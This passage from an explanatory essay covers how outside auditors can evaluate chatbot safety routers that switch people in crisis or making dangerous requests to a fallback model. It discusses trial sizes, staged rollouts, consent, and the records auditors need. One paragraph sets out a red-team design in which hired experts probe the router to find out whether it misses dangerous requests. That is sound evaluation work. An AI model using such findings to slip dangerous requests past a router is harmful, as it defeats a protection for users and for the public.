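Serious outcomes are also so rare that a trial needs a huge number of people. Suppose 0.10% of people attempt suicide within a month without the router, and 0.08% do with it. A trial would need about 360,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the auditor measured harmful replies instead, and these fell from 10% to 8%, about 3,300 people per group would be enough. But a better reply matters only if it changes what happens to the person.

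### Staged rollout and follow-up

A company can also turn the router on for different groups of users at different times, in random order. Everyone eventually gets it, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison.

Suppose harmful replies fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 conversations in the early group, and from 10 to 9 in the waiting group. Something other than the router, perhaps a model update, must have improved replies in both groups. The router then prevented about 3 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. Without the waiting group, the company would have attributed the whole drop of 4 to the router.

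A staged rollout is better than a trial near the threshold at showing how people adapt, because whole communities learn about the router and discuss it. But people in groups that don't have the router yet also hear about it, and they may start hiding their distress too. OpenAI's September 2025 test of its router could have provided such a comparison, but the results OpenAI published that autumn didn't include one.

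To learn whether people are better off, someone has to ask them or look at other records. A service could invite users in advance to join a study, then ask a month later whether they had got help, felt worse or stopped using the chatbot. With permission, researchers could also check health records. People in the worst condition may be the least likely to answer, so the auditor would need to report how many in each group didn't respond.

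Auditors can learn more about actual use from real conversations than from simulations, and reviewing conversations is easier than following people over time. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited more than 20,000 real conversations because nobody knows how closely simulated tests resemble real use. The researchers included the tested product's maker, so an outside check would still be valuable.

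To test routing for dangerous requests, a company can hire security experts and randomly assign them to the default model, the router, or the fallback model alone, with the same targets and the same amount of time. It shouldn't run the experiment on suspected attackers, because half of them would get the stronger model. If the experts get just as far with the router as with the default model, the router isn't providing any protection. If they get much further with the router than with the fallback model alone, the router is probably missing dangerous requests or letting useful partial answers through.

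### Is it right to leave someone in crisis on the default model?

In any trial with a comparison group, some people who might have benefited from a switch won't get one. In medicine, researchers usually justify this by saying that experts don't know which treatment is better. The same justification works for trials of some routers. After October 2025, for example, it was unclear whether GPT-5 Instant or GPT-5 Thinking was the better fallback model for a person in crisis, because each did better on some of OpenAI's tests.

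The argument doesn't hold when there is good evidence that the default model is dangerous. By late 2025, it would have been hard to defend a trial that deliberately kept delusional users on GPT-4o.

A silent run raises a similar issue. Once the classifier flags someone as possibly suicidal, the company has a warning it didn't have before and is choosing not to act on it. The company can reduce this problem by running the classifier on old conversations, although some of those people may still be in danger. It can also act immediately on the highest scores and stay silent only on the rest.

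Auditors could also design a trial in which nobody goes without help. One group could get the fallback model, while the other stays on the default model with stricter instructions and a crisis line's number on the screen. This trial would compare the two kinds of protection, but it couldn't show whether either was better than none.

People in crisis can't be expected to read a consent form, so the service should ask for permission when users sign up or change their settings. An independent board should be able to see the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is doing worse.

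Not testing is also risky. A company that turns a router on for everyone at once is still experimenting on its users, but without a comparison group that could reveal a mistake. If the router were like Router B, the company might never know. A careful trial of borderline cases seems easier to justify, provided that it excludes people in obvious danger.

### The records an auditor needs

An outside auditor can run simulations without a company's help, but needs the company's records to study real switches. For each reply, these should include:

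- the model the user chose, the model that answered, and the time
- the classifier's score, the threshold and the risk category, including for messages it didn't flag
- what the classifier was reading when it raised the flag, and how much of the reply the user had already seen
- whether the switch was new or continued an earlier one
- any failed switch, such as a refusal because the fallback model was unavailable
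- what the user saw, and whether they then reworded the message, changed the model back or left

The auditor also needs a dated list of changes to the models, classifiers, thresholds and instructions. Without it, the auditor could attribute a drop in harmful replies to routing when a model update caused it.

An auditor needs the scores for unflagged messages to estimate how many people the router missed and to compare people on either side of the threshold. These scores are easy to overlook because the messages weren't rerouted.

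People who test Claude through the API can already get some of this information. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, records the model the tester requested, the model that answered, the number of requests the fallback model served and the chain of handovers. The chain is empty if sticky routing sent a message straight to the fallback model. So if one block leads to nine more messages on the fallback model, the log shows ten requests served by that model but only one block.

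Inspect also helps auditors tell a refusal from a lack of ability. By default, a task that ends in a refusal usually scores zero, like a task the model tried and failed. Testers can change a setting so that a refusal appears as an error instead.

The log has gaps, though. According to Inspect's documentation, the API doesn't report the risk category when a fallback model answers, but the example in Anthropic's developer guide includes one, so an auditor would have to check what the API returns. Inspect also records only the tester's own requests, so its log can't show how a router handles requests from the public.

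Real users' records are sensitive, particularly if they concern suicide, but an auditor doesn't always need to read the conversations. Scores, times and model names are enough to calculate delays and count switches, and the company could let reviewers read a small sample of conversations on its own computers. Companies will sometimes cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed agreements giving Transluce special access for its study, and Transluce published a template of the contract and described how the arrangement might have affected its independence.

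That access was voluntary, and it is unclear whether any law requires a company to give an outside auditor its routing records. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, reports that two US state laws now require a crisis protocol. A company could have a protocol without letting anyone check whether it works. As part of its compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Anthropic brings in outside evaluators, whose work informs its decisions about large-scale risks and whether to release a model. But testing a model before release doesn't show what later happened to the people whose conversations the router switched.
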